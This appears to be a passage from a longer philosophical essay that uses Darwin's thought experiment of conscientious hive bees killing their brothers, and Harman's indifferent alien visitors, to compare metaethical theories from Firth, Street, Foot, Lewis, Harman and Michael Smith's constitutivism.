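Charles Darwin considered what members of another species with a conscience would think they owed one another, whereas Hume had asked what we would owe a weaker species living among us. In *Descent of Man*, Darwin proposed that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a moral sense once its intellect had developed about as far as ours, though not necessarily the same moral sense. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he thought, unmarried women would, like worker bees, "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere.

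This is only a slight exaggeration of what bees do. The males, called drones, mate and do no other work. When food runs short in autumn, the workers, who are their sisters, drive them out to die. Queens also kill rival queens.

### How a bee could have a conscience

Hale (2021), in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, says that Darwin wanted to show that natural selection could account for the noblest parts of human morality. His explanation begins with animals that enjoy one another's company, feel some sympathy and help their companions. These social instincts are always present. Hunger is stronger while it lasts, but it soon passes, and an animal that has eaten can't easily recall what it was like. So an animal with a good memory would feel dissatisfied when it remembered putting its hunger before a companion, because the social instinct it neglected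 would remain after the hunger had gone. Once the animals could talk, the group could tell its members how to behave, and habit would strengthen their obedience.

This explanation applies whatever the lasting instincts are for. A thinking worker bee who spared a drone might later feel miserable about it, as a person might after letting down a friend. Darwin says an "inward monitor" would tell her she ought to have followed the other impulse. He compares conscience with the sense of beauty, which various animals have although they admire very different things.

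Darwin is mainly talking about inherited instincts, although his phrase about people "reared" like bees suggests a change of upbringing. A human baby raised in a commune run like a hive would still have human instincts. The case is more interesting if it is about creatures whose ancestors evolved under hive conditions, and who therefore want to kill a brother as naturally as we want to protect one.

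### Cobbe's protest and Sidgwick's superior bee

In her essay "Darwinism in Morals", Frances Power Cobbe objected to the example. She was a campaigner who, according to *Ascent of woman*, saw the emancipation of women and the protection of animals as closely connected. She complained that Darwin's bees reversed the principles of social duty. She also feared that people would generally accept his theory of ethics, and wrote that its triumph would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind".

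Darwin replied in a note to the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874). He took Cobbe to mean that among the bees, doing one's duty would tend to injure individuals, and said she had overlooked that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community. As for her prediction that virtue would end, he hoped that few people held their belief in its permanence so weakly.

His first answer confuses what an instinct is for with what the animal wants. Humans evolved a liking for sweet things because sugar supplies energy, but a child who wants a sweet isn't trying to get energy. Similarly, natural selection may have favoured killing drones because it saves honey, while the bee who does it simply wants the drones dead. If so, the good of the community explains why she has that desire but isn't part of what she wants. His second answer does little more than dismiss Cobbe's fear. She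 could reasonably ask why people should keep trusting their conscience after learning that it would have been quite different if their ancestors had lived in hives.

Henry Sidgwick, who was less troubled by the example, remarked in his review of Cobbe's *Darwinism in Morals, and Other Essays* that a superior bee would surely look for "a milder solution" to the problem of population. Darwin quoted this too, but doubted it. He said that, judging by the habits of many of the peoples he called savages, humans had dealt with the problem by killing baby girls, by letting women have several husbands and by promiscuity.

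Darwin's evidence doesn't fully answer Sidgwick's point, because it concerns what human beings have done with the knowledge and resources they had, while Sidgwick was speaking of an improved bee. Such a bee would have a milder method available. Workers build the large cells in which the queen lays male eggs, so they could build fewer of these cells in spring and have fewer brothers to get rid of in autumn.

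Whether she would want this method depends on how she has improved. Suppose she has only become better informed and more consistent. If she kills drones to save honey, she may well prefer to build fewer cells, since this saves honey earlier and with less fighting. But if she regards the killing as a sacred duty in itself, information about cells won't change her mind, and she may even want more drones to do her duty more often. Sidgwick could feel sure of the result only if his superior bee also had some dislike of killing. She might have that already, since Darwin attributes some sympathy for their companions to all social animals. Or Sidgwick might have given it to her without noticing, because a dislike of killing is part of what humans mean by "superior".

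### Two questions about one hive

Sidgwick and Darwin were discussing what a better bee would want. A human reader who is shocked by the example is more likely to be asking what ought to happen in a hive, by her own lights. The function *W = f(P, I, C)* separates the two. Let B be a thinking bee's starting psychology, H a human being's, and C the hive in autumn, with its honey, its drones and the coming winter. What an idealized bee would want the bee to do is

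*f(B, I, C)*,

and what an idealized human being would want the bee to do is

*f(H, I, C)*.

In the first formula, idealization starts from the desires of the bee's species. In the second, it starts from human desires, and the bee's species is part of the circumstances, along with the facts that bees can't survive the winter without stores and that drones don't gather any.

The answers can agree in one autumn and differ in the next. In an invented example, a hive has 10,000 workers, 1,000 drones and enough honey to get 10,000 bees through the winter. If they all share the honey, it runs out before spring and all 11,000 die, but if the workers drive out the drones, only the 1,000 drones die. An idealized human who cared about every bee's life would want the workers to drive out the drones, unless there was a gentler way to save the hive. An idealized bee would want the same thing, whether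 she cared about the hive or about killing drones.

The next year, a beekeeper leaves enough sugar syrup to feed another 1,000 bees. The idealized human being now wants the workers to spare the drones. An idealized bee who wanted to kill the drones only to save the hive no longer has any reason to, but one who wants them dead as an end in itself still does. So a thinking bee and a human being could share all the basic reasons that bear on the hive and differ only because the bee lives in it. Or they could have different basic reasons that happen to lead to the same advice whenever honey is short.

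The idealized human being also has to consider the bees' urges, as the squash player's advisor considered his rage. Darwin notes that migratory birds are miserable if something stops them from migrating. A worker who had to spare the drones might be miserable too, and an advisor who cared about her would count that against sparing them. But then her desire matters only because frustrating it makes her miserable. If a drug could remove the urge painlessly, the idealized human being would probably want her to take it, while the idealized bee might regard it much as we would regard a drug that stopped us from loving our children.

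Once the two questions are separated, Cobbe's complaint about reversed duties is much weaker. The bees' devotion to killing their brothers is an answer to the first question, and it doesn't imply anything about what humans should do or what they should want for bees. To conclude from the bees' conscience that killing brothers is right for bees, one must also assume that a creature's reasons depend on its own idealized desires. Idealized-desire theorists accept that premise. Some philosophers have instead tried to define right and wrong by the reactions of one ideal figure for everyone, which raises the question of what species that figure belongs to.

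### Firth's "normal" observer

Roderick Firth published the best-known version of this proposal in 1952. He held that to call an act right is to say, roughly, that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Kawall explains that, on such theories, the observer's favourable attitude makes the act right, so the observer does more than detect rightness.

Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts and is "omnipercipient", meaning able to imagine them all vividly. The observer is also consistent, and is disinterested and dispassionate, with no special stake in or feeling for particular people or things. The observer is normal in all other respects, which Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, describes as being "otherwise human".

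The reactions of Firth's ideal observer depend heavily on the condition that the observer be otherwise normal, because knowledge and calm don't by themselves make anyone favour one thing over another. An observer who knew exactly how much a drone suffers while starving, but had no further psychology, might not react at all. Firth considered adding love and compassion to his list but decided against it, on the grounds that they are useful to a judge because of the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them. That is plausible for a normal human being, who usually minds suffering once she pictures it clearly and has nothing to gain from it. But a normal bee who met all of Firth's other conditions might approve of the drone's death, even if she pictured it just as clearly and had nothing to gain from it.

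So "normal" has to mean normal for some species. If each species takes it to mean normal for itself, then "wrong" means one thing when a human being uses it and another when a bee does. Firth wanted to avoid this, since he was looking for an analysis on which moral terms mean the same thing whoever uses them. If "normal" always means normal for human beings, the meaning stays fixed, but a bee who calls something wrong is then making a claim about human psychology. It would be hard to explain to her why she should care whether that claim was true.

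Campbell wants to drop the condition. He imagines an observer who strongly wants everyone to raise their left arm briefly at 4.23 p.m. on a Tuesday. If the observer may have any psychology compatible with the listed virtues, nothing rules out this desire, and raising one's arm at that time would be morally valuable. Campbell's own observer is informed, rational and benevolent, and has only the psychology needed for those traits. Benevolence here means caring impartially, and for its own sake, about the welfare of conscious creatures. If bees are conscious, this observer would want drones to live whenever the hive could support them, and the bees' species would matter only because it determines what is good for them.

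This removes the accidents of human taste, but only by putting benevolence into the definition. Someone on the bees' side could define a minimal observer who cares only about the honour of the hive, and that observer would be just as free of irrelevant attitudes. Campbell admits that a person could fail to care what a benevolent observer would want without being irrational, though he thinks she would at least be bizarre. He finds it reassuring that almost all of us have a moral sense and are already benevolent towards ourselves and those close to us. But that is a fact about human beings, so the theory again relies on human nature, this time to explain why anyone should take it seriously.

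Campbell also considers a compromise, inspired by the philosopher Bernard Gert, that keeps many idealized but otherwise human observers and counts only the attitudes they all share. He thinks this loses the appeal of a human observer, because it ignores whatever made her like us. Extending the compromise to bees would mean ignoring even more. Idealized bees and idealized human beings might agree that communities should survive the winter, but they would share no attitude about how to treat brothers.

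### Street and the evolved starting point

Cobbe feared that people who learned where their conscience came from would stop trusting it. In a 2006 paper, *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street used a related idea to argue against realism, which she defines as the view that some truths about value hold independently of anyone's evaluative attitudes.

Street starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. Most people think they have a reason to do what will keep them alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures who felt the opposite would have left few descendants. She suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, males might have felt that killing another male's cubs was called for. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might have felt overwhelmingly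 devoted to the community and hardly cared about our own survival.

Realists then have to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the truths about value. If there is no relation, selection would have pushed our values towards whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if those values were also true. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognize truths about value. Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis and that a simpler one explains the same facts. People who felt they had reason to look after their children tended to do so, and therefore had more surviving descendants, whether or not it was independently true that they had such a reason.

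Street agrees that people can think critically about their values and correct the ones that evolution got wrong, but she points out that they can only assess some values by relying on others, which selection has also influenced. The result of even very thorough reflection therefore depends heavily on the psychology it starts from. If a thinking bee who feels sorry for a drone tests her pity against her devotion to the hive, her memory of past winters and her admiration for sisters who did their duty, she will probably conclude that it is a weakness. A human being who uses the same method to test an urge to kill her brother against the rest of her values will conclude that she should not kill him.

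Realists have answered in two main ways. David Enoch, who also raised the objection about checking a watch, supposes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection has pushed us towards values that promote survival, and therefore towards values that are at least roughly right, though not because they were right. Reasoning can then improve on them. This removes the coincidence if we may assume that survival is good, but Street thinks this assumes the kind of judgment in question. Thinking bees could give the same argument, starting from the claim that a hive's survival is good, and conclude that their values are roughly right too.

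Enoch can account for the bees, however. On his view they could be roughly right, since hives do contain creatures whose survival is good, but wrong about killing their brothers. He would then expect the views of bees and human beings who reasoned well to converge, and Sidgwick's confidence in a milder solution would be reasonable. Street has no grounds to expect this, because on her positive view a creature's reasons depend on what withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of its other values. She accepts that a coherent enough creature could have reason to do what we find appalling.

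The other realist answer gives reason a larger role. Evolution gave us enough arithmetic to keep count of predators, and we went on to prove theorems that never helped anyone survive. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that something similar happened in ethics. They defend Sidgwick's principle that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. They think an evolutionary explanation can't discredit this principle, because selection would hardly have favoured people who cared as much about strangers as about their own children.

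This would explain how a bee could become superior in Sidgwick's sense. She would see that a drone's life matters as much as a worker's, although her instincts told her otherwise. But the principle may depend more on evolution than this explanation assumes. People might reach it, as in Hubin's example, by extending an evolved concern for their friends to strangers. A bee would start with concern for her hive. If she thought of individual bees as we think of cells in a body, extending that concern might lead her to care equally about all hives without caring what happened to a drone.

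Jurjako (2024) draws the same moral from his love for his children. In the preface to *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, he remarks that this love is evidence against realism about mind-independent norms. He presumably means that natural selection would have produced it whether or not such norms existed. He holds that reasons are based on the practical natures of rational individuals and their dealings with one another.

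Idealized-desire theorists can welcome Street's argument, because they don't need evolved desires to match anything independent of those desires. On their view, the bee's reasons come from what she would want after reflection, so it would take no coincidence for those desires to be correct. But they have to accept that a different evolutionary history would have produced different reasons, unless they can show that all idealized agents would agree whatever desires they started with.

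### The life form as the standard

Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson connect species with value in another way. They start from what kind of living thing a creature is, rather than from what it would want, and they judge its desires by its kind.

In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson asks the reader to imagine a jellyfish expert who finds a strange specimen on a distant reef. Its tentacles are short, it has too many mouths, and its bell spreads out like an umbrella. She first takes it for a deformed cross jelly, a species she knows. But she then finds that this reef and another many miles away are full of them, and realizes she has found a new species, the umbrella jelly. The first specimen would have been a badly deformed cross jelly, but it is a sound umbrella jelly.

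A naturalist can write the natural history of a species in sentences such as "the umbrella jelly has one hundred and forty-four tentacles". These sentences describe how the creature lives, not how often something happens. The natural history can include the fact that an umbrella jelly lays hundreds of eggs, which develop first into polyps and then into adults, even though very few of the eggs get that far. It also supports judgments about individuals, such as that a specimen with only a hundred and forty tentacles is missing some. Thompson calls these judgments of natural goodness or badness, and he wants to make room for the view that some judgments about human action are of the same sort.

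Foot defended that view in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She thought a wolf who eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective, and so is a bee who finds nectar but doesn't dance to tell the others where it is. Human beings also depend on one another. They need promises, for example, to get help they can't get by force or affection. So on her view, someone who doesn't care about keeping his word has a defective will, in roughly the way that an animal with poor sight has defective eyes.

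On this approach, a worker bee who spares her brothers is a defective hive bee, whatever she would want after reflection, and a woman who kills her brothers is a defective human being. These judgments don't conflict, because they apply different standards. Foot would also disagree with Williams about the patient who has no interest in his health. In her view, caring about one's health is part of how human beings live well, so his indifference is a defect and he still has a reason to take the medicine.

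That is an advantage over idealization for anyone who thinks a person's deepest desires can be at fault. But a thinking bee creates a difficulty for it. In *Two Sorts of Naturalism*, John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. Once the wolf can consider alternatives to what wolves naturally do, it can ask why it should hunt with the pack, and telling it that wolves need to hunt together doesn't settle what this wolf should do. A thinking bee could likewise know the natural history of hive bees and still ask why it gives her a reason to kill her brothers.

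Thompson's jellyfish example suggests that a bee who can ask for reasons may no longer have the life form of the hive bee, in which case the old standard doesn't apply to her. If a whole population of such bees generally controlled their numbers by building fewer drone cells, sparing a brother would be as normal for them as a wide bell is for an umbrella jelly. But if she is the only one, it is hard to say whether she is a sound member of a new kind or a defective member of the old one. Sidgwick assumes she isn't defective when he calls her "superior".

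Deciding what belongs in the human natural history is also hard. Darwin thought that many societies had controlled their numbers by killing baby girls. Foot would presumably deny that this is part of how human beings live well, and its frequency wouldn't refute her, since natural histories aren't statistics. But then we need a way to tell what belongs in the history without relying on the moral judgments it is supposed to support. Thompson argues that we know the human form from the inside, as creatures who have it, as well as by observation. That may be right, and it would make our position quite different from that of the expert on the reef. But a thinking bee would then also know her own form, with its own duties, from the inside.

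### Seasickness, sleaze and the rigid reading

In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999) explicitly ties value to our psychology. He argues that something is a value if and only if we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. He calls the theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, though people can still be wrong about what they would value under ideal conditions.

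Lewis saw that we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze. It would seem to follow that they might have been good, which sounds absurd. He says that his theory doesn't quite have this consequence, but that it comes "too close for comfort".

Whether it follows depends on how we read the definition. Let V(v, x, w) mean that people with the psychology they have in world v would, under ideal conditions, value x as it occurs in world w. Let @ be the actual world.

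*Non-rigid reading: x is a value in w if and only if V(w, x, w).*

*Rigid reading: x is a value in w if and only if V(@, x, w).*

On the non-rigid reading, we judge each world by the dispositions of the people in it. If s is a world where people are disposed to value seasickness, then V(s, seasickness, s) is true and seasickness is a value in s. On the rigid reading, we judge every world by our actual dispositions. We would not value the seasickness of the people in s however vividly we imagined it, so V(@, seasickness, s) is false and seasickness is not a value in s.

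The same readings apply to Darwin's bees. Here x is killing one's brothers in autumn, and the two worlds are the actual one, with its human beings, and a hive world in which our ancestors evolved as bees did.

| Whose idealized dispositions | Killing brothers in the human world | Killing brothers in the hive world |
|---|---|---|
| Human beings' | Against | Against, unless the hive would otherwise starve |
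| Thinking bees' | In favour, if they value it for its own sake | In favour |

The non-rigid reading gives us the top left and bottom right cells, so the killing is bad in our world but good in the one where we evolved like bees. A human who uses the rigid reading gets the top row, so she can say that if we had evolved like bees, we would have thought it a duty to kill our brothers and would have been wrong, at least in years when the hive had plenty of honey.

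The same two questions apply to the hive. To judge the hive world non-rigidly is to ask what an idealized bee would want, f(B, I, C), and to judge it rigidly is to ask what an idealized human being would want done there, f(H, I, C). The rigid reading doesn't condemn everything the bees do, because their needs still count as circumstances, but the standard depends on human psychology rather than theirs.

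The rigid reading fits how most people think about cruelty. Gibbard wanted himself not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be, and the rigid reading builds that attitude into the meaning of "value". It fits less well with taste, because if we had all evolved to find grass delicious, we would not have been wrong to enjoy it. The rigid reading can allow for this if our actual dispositions favour people enjoying whatever they like to eat.

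Lewis thought that rigidity makes the worry harder to express but doesn't remove it. A thinking bee can use the rigid reading too, and when she does, "the actual world" refers to her world. She gets the bottom row of the table, and she says that if bees had evolved like apes, they would have wrongly neglected their duty to kill their brothers. She is correctly following the same rule as the human being. We can also express the worry about our own world. If it turned out that, under ideal conditions, we really were disposed to value seasickness, then on the rigid reading seasickness would be a value.

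Michael Smith makes a similar complaint in his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value*, his symposium with Lewis and Johnston. He compares caring about justice with loving a city. The people of Leningrad who defended it during the siege could admit that they loved it because they had grown up there, and that they would have loved Berlin if they had grown up in Berlin. They had no grounds to disapprove of Berliners. Smith thinks we would rightly panic if our concern for justice turned out to be like that. It wouldn't help someone to learn that he also dislikes the person he is in other possible worlds, where he cares only for himself. In one of those worlds, he dislikes the person he is here for caring about anyone else. The attitudes are symmetrical, and each looks peculiar beside the other. Smith concludes that we need a justification for caring about justice.

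Suppose people define the metre as the actual length of a certain metal bar. If the bar had been longer, it would have been more than a metre long. But people would then have used the word "metre" for a different length, and they would have measured tables as well as we do. The rigidity of the definition fixes what we should say about other possible bars, but it gives no reason to prefer ours. That doesn't matter for measurement, because any length would do, but we do care which standard we have for killing.

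Lewis's doubt therefore seems right. Rigidity gives the correct verdict on sentences like "if we had valued sleaze, it would have been good", but it doesn't change the explanation of value. Killing one's brother is still bad because of how we happen to be disposed. A defender of the theory can say that no better explanation is available and that we should stop wanting one. She can add that a realist bee would be just as sure that its own values were the objective ones, so realism doesn't give humans or bees a way to persuade each other. That is true, but realists can at least say that one side is mistaken.

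Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, criticizes the theory using a case from our own world. Lewis held that values could not differ from what we are disposed to value, and he asked anyone who disagreed to describe a specific case in detail. Svavarsdóttir mentions someone who cares a lot about keeping her surroundings clean and neat but doubts that this has great value, and she thinks a theological story could supply the detail Lewis wanted. A religious bee could tell such a story. She might believe that the maker of the hives gave workers a love of killing as a test, and that the right thing was to resist it. The story may be false, but the bee seems to understand it, and it is about a value that no bee is disposed to hold. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis hasn't successfully defended his theory as an account of our ordinary concept of value, though it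 might be worth adopting as a reform of that concept.

Rigidity has another limit, which is hard to see in Darwin's example because that example concerns how our own ancestors might have evolved. Suppose that explorers found a colony of thinking bees in a remote valley. The bees would live in the actual world, so judging every world by actual dispositions would no longer tell us whose dispositions to use. Lewis asks who "we" are, and Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes the trouble such theories face if the people included are not disposed alike. If "we" includes the bees, then perhaps nothing about the treatment of brothers is a value, because we share no response to it. Lewis preferred "we" to mean the speaker and those disposed as she is. In that case, an explorer who says that killing one's brothers is bad and a bee who says that it is good are both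 telling the truth, and Firth's attempt to keep moral terms from varying with the speaker fails.

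## Harman's visitors from outer space and reasons for every agent

In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975; published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, 2015), Gilbert Harman imagines that intelligent beings from outer space land on Earth with no concern for human life or happiness. They don't care that something they are about to do will injure us, and Harman says that the prospect of harming us gives them no reason to avoid doing it.

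Harman thought it would be odd to say that these visitors ought not to harm us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would resist them and judge them to be terrible enemies to drive off or even destroy, but we would not judge that they were failing to do what they ought.

### Judgments that presuppose a motive

Harman draws the same conclusion about some human beings. If cannibals capture and eat the only survivor of a shipwreck, he thinks we may call them savages but won't say that they ought not to have eaten their prisoner. He also describes a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who learned as a child to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. He is assigned to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. A moral argument against the killing would only make him laugh. Only practical difficulties, such as the risk of getting caught, could give him a reason to stop.

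Harman calls "he ought not to do it" and "it was wrong of him to do it" inner judgments. A speaker who makes an inner judgment implies that the person judged has reasons to act differently, and the speaker endorses those reasons. Other moral judgments don't imply this. We can call the killer a criminal, and say how terrible it is that such people go around murdering bank managers, without supposing that he has any reason to stop. So Harman can still say that it would be terrible if the visitors massacred human beings.

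Harman explains inner judgments in terms of tacit agreements, in which each member of a group intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well. The visitors have no such agreement with us. Harman thinks an act can be wrong in relation to one agreement and not in relation to another, just as a dog can be large for a chihuahua without being large for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether the dog is simply large.

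Harman infers that "Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews" sounds odd because we think that moral considerations could not have motivated Hitler. He notes that the sentence sounds too weak, but perhaps any such sentence would sound too weak for a crime of that size. He answers this objection by comparing Hitler with Stalin, whose crimes were also enormous. An admirer might believe that Stalin dreaded the murder of millions but went ahead in anguish, to prevent what he took to be an even greater disaster. If we accepted that picture, we could say without much oddness that Stalin still ought not to have done it.

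The comparison is a good one, but not everyone judges these sentences as Harman does. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman recalls asking students about Martians who are invulnerable to human weapons, do not care about human beings and have "no reason whatsoever" to refrain from harming them. Some students say at once that it would not be wrong of the Martians to harm people. Others say that it would be wrong and that the Martians have a moral reason not to, but give this up when Harman reminds them of what he asked them to suppose. A third group say they thought he meant only that the Martians had no self-interested reason, and that they can't see how the Martians could lack a moral one.

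Harman can stipulate that the visitors don't care about us, since that is a fact about their psychology. But it follows that they have no reason to spare us only if reasons depend on what an agent cares about. In the 1975 article, Harman acknowledges that he is simply assuming that Immanuel Kant was wrong to look for a source of motivation in reason itself, and he leaves the full discussion for another time. His example therefore illustrates what this assumption implies without supporting it.

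Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, describes Harman's view as a relativistic form of moral rationalism. A moral rationalist holds that if someone is morally obliged to do something, she has a reason to do it. Harman agrees, and adds that reasons depend on desires, so obligations vary from person to person. Kant was also a moral rationalist, but he thought that agents have the relevant reasons because they are rational agents. Smith sides with Kant. He and Harman can therefore agree that the visitors are obliged to spare us only if they have a reason to, while disagreeing about whether they have one.

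Their disagreement concerns basic reasons, which correspond roughly to what Harman (1978) calls ultimate moral demands. When countries have different traffic rules, we can state a more general demand that applies to all drivers and explain the differences by their situations. On Harman's view, we can't explain the visitors' freedom to harm us in this way.

### Eccentrics who make no mistake

An idealized-desire theorist might hope that the visitors would start to care about us if they were better informed and more consistent. Sharon Street, whose evolutionary argument against realism used the example of social insects, rejects this hope. In her 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", she considers what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, imaginary people with bizarre aims who have all the facts right and whose values fit together perfectly.

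Her title refers to an example of Derek Parfit's. A man cares equally about the quality of his experiences in every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would rather have an agonizing operation next Tuesday than a slightly uncomfortable one next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational. Street thinks it looks irrational mainly because we haven't imagined the man in enough detail.

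*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that argues against Street, reports that she distinguishes two versions of the story. In the first, the man is indifferent only to future Tuesdays. At midnight on Monday his preferences change, and he bitterly regrets having booked the operation. Street points out that he would then be working against himself, since on other days he would plot to make sure that he suffered on Tuesday. In the second, Tuesday's pain doesn't trouble him even on Tuesday. He is then much stranger than Parfit's description suggests, but he is also more consistent, and it is less obvious what mistake he is making.

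For Street, an agent whose aims survive every correction has reason to pursue them, however odd they are. Hubin's man who loves other people's suffering and Harman's visitors could both be agents of this kind. If idealization only adds information and removes inconsistency, the visitors' idealized psychology need not include any wish to spare us, because their starting psychology contains nothing from which such a wish could develop.

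Even one eccentric threatened Smith's earlier demand for convergence among fully rational agents. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* illustrates this with Harman's example of a successful criminal whose disregard for outsiders does not come from inattention, ignorance, faulty reasoning or weakness of will. If he is fully rational and still wants to rob and injure them, convergence fails.

### Smith's 2013 argument

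Since giving up his hope that moral argument would lead rational agents to agree, Smith has tried to show that certain desires belong to ideal agency itself, an approach philosophers call constitutivism. *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (Smith 2013) starts from Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that some kinds of thing have a standard of success built into them. Anyone who knows what a toaster is knows that a good one browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar steals things without getting caught. Smith thinks that agents have such a standard too, unlike pebbles, smudges and clouds. An agent acts on beliefs to get what she wants, so a good agent is very good at knowing what the world is like and at realizing her desires in it.

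This alone would not help us against the visitors, who might be excellent at both. But Smith argues that the two abilities conflict if an ideal agent can want anything at all. Suppose an agent wants, for its own sake, to believe some proposition p. To exercise both abilities fully, she would have to meet two conditions:

*Realizing her desire: if she wants to believe p, she believes p, whether or not p is true.*

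*Knowing the world: if p is false, she does not believe p.*

An ideal agent who wants to believe something false can't both satisfy that desire and know the truth. For example, a visitor might want to believe that her home planet is safe when it has just burned up. Smith concludes that the description of the ideal agent contains a contradiction.

Someone who follows Hume could say that an ideal agent needs only one of the two abilities. But an agent without knowledge would rarely get what she wants, and one who never got what she wanted would hardly be ideal. Smith thinks a better reply is that agents get a separate score for each ability, and that a higher score for one can mean a lower score for the other. He grants that this is possible, but thinks we should accept such a divided ideal only if nothing could make the agent's mind more unified.

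Smith proposes that a desire could remove the conflict. Suppose every ideal agent has a desire not to interfere with her present exercise of her ability to know the world, and that this desire overrides whatever else she happens to want. The visitor will then let herself find out what happened to her planet. Smith can't think of any other mental state that would remove the conflict equally well, so he infers that this desire is part of being ideal.

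Smith then extends the argument over time. He thinks that someone who wants to believe p next year, whatever the evidence, falls as far short of the ideal as someone who wants to believe it now. So an ideal agent must also want not to interfere with her later knowledge, and want to do what she can to remain capable of knowing things. The same goes for her ability to realize her desires. Someone who wants p to be true next year, and lays traps for her future self in case she changes her mind, is also less than ideal.

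This gives Smith an objection to at least one of Street's eccentrics. If Parfit's man will be in agony on Tuesday and will mind it, the agony may leave him unable to do anything he wants to do that day. His ideal counterpart would want him, on Monday, not to inflict it on himself. But if the pain doesn't trouble him on Tuesday either, and he can still do what he wants, Smith has no obvious objection to the operation. The theory only restricts eccentric aims that damage someone's agency, so it allows a man to spend his life counting blades of grass if he wants to.

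So far the argument concerns only the agent herself. Smith finally argues that it would be ad hoc to stop there. An agent directly controls only her present beliefs and desires. She can influence her future ones but not directly control them, and much the same is true of other people's. He therefore concludes that an ideal agent wants to help and not interfere, meaning that she wants to leave everyone's abilities free and to do what she can to make sure that those who depend on her have such abilities.

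If this is right, every agent has a reason to help and not interfere, since reasons depend on what one's ideal counterpart wants. The ideal counterparts of Harman's visitors would want them to spare us, although nothing in V favours doing so. In the accounts of Williams and Railton, the desires must come from P or develop out of it, whereas Smith's idealization procedure, I, can add desires that P lacks altogether.

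Someone might reject the argument at two points. They might question the preference for a unified mind, much as Hubin doubted whether making desires more coherent always improves them. They might also accept a universal reason but reject the extension to other people. According to the abstract in PhilArchive's *Citations of A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, Olof Leffler argued in 2023 that even theories that base reasons on desires must recognize one universal desire, which gives everyone a reason to know their surroundings. Harman's visitors could have that reason and still use what they learned to hunt us more efficiently.

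### Two vulnerabilities

Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, defends the same two desires in another way. In this version, an ideal agent's abilities are both maximal and robust. They are maximal if she could know the world whatever it was like, and realize her desires whatever they were, as far as either is possible. They are robust if they don't depend on luck, so that she would still do very well in a range of similar but slightly less than ideal situations.

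Smith argues that such an agent must overcome two vulnerabilities. The first is to her own earlier self. If she knows a great deal today only because she happened not to feel like deceiving herself yesterday, her knowledge is fragile. Simply as an ideal agent, she must therefore have wanted to develop her abilities and not to interfere with their later use. She also needs enough self-control to act on these desires when she feels apathetic or tempted.

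An agent is also vulnerable to other agents. If her neighbours tell her the truth only because they feel like it, she could know far less tomorrow. She may also have needed other people's help to become capable of anything. So Smith says that an ideal agent must live among other ideal agents, all of whom want everyone to have an agent's abilities and want not to interfere with their use.

The disputed step is the one from oneself to others. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, says it has long been controversial for constitutivists in general, and reports two further arguments of Smith's for it. The first is that it would be arbitrary for an agent who relies on other people as well as on herself to care only about her own abilities, since the others have the same interest in being left alone. The second is that her reasons for keeping her abilities in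 working order would remain even if she changed so much while reasoning that she ended up a different person.

The 2025 argument explains very well why an agent would want other people to be helpful, but less well why she would want to be helpful herself. Suppose that the visitors live with a servant species that by nature adores them, never deceives them and raises their young. The visitors would be secure without caring about anyone else. Smith could say that the servants are not ideal agents, because they are vulnerable to the visitors. Smith could also say that their devotion might fail one day, whereas an ideal agent can't lose her desire to help and remain ideal. But this only means that we would stop calling her ideal if she lost it. She is no less likely than the servants to lose the desire, unless her self-control is more reliable than their nature.

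Harman's Martians make this harder still. No human weapon can hurt them, and they presumably learned to build spaceships without our help. If concern for others depends on needing them, a Martian has little need to extend it to us.

### What the surroundings change

If the argument works, though, every agent has reasons to help and not interfere, as well as a reason to do whatever else she wants. Smith counts only the reasons to help and not interfere as moral, because they don't depend on what the agent happens to want.

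Creatures of any species have these reasons, provided they can think of helping and not interfering as options. Species matters even less to who is protected. Smith includes human infants, people with serious cognitive impairments and all sorts of animals, because they can know something about the world and get things they want in it. On this view, Hume was wrong to think that we would owe no justice to rational creatures too weak to resist us, and the Martians still have reasons to help and not interfere even though they are invulnerable.

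Whether an act counts as interference depends on the circumstances. Smith imagines a scale of pains from extreme agony, which can leave someone unable to act, to a feeling too faint to hinder anyone. There is no exact point on the scale where causing pain becomes interference. The same act might fall at a different place on the scale for a different species. If a radio signal that humans can't feel left the visitors unable to think, we would have a reason to switch off our transmitters that we don't have now.

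The reasons also vary in weight. A reason not to interfere is stronger when interfering would do more damage to someone's ability to act. When the reasons conflict, Smith says, we should choose the option whose mix of helping, not interfering and living as one likes is closest to the mix in a world where all agents are ideal. He admits that this comparison is vague. Sometimes helping matters more than not interfering, sometimes the reverse, and sometimes a person's own projects matter more than both.

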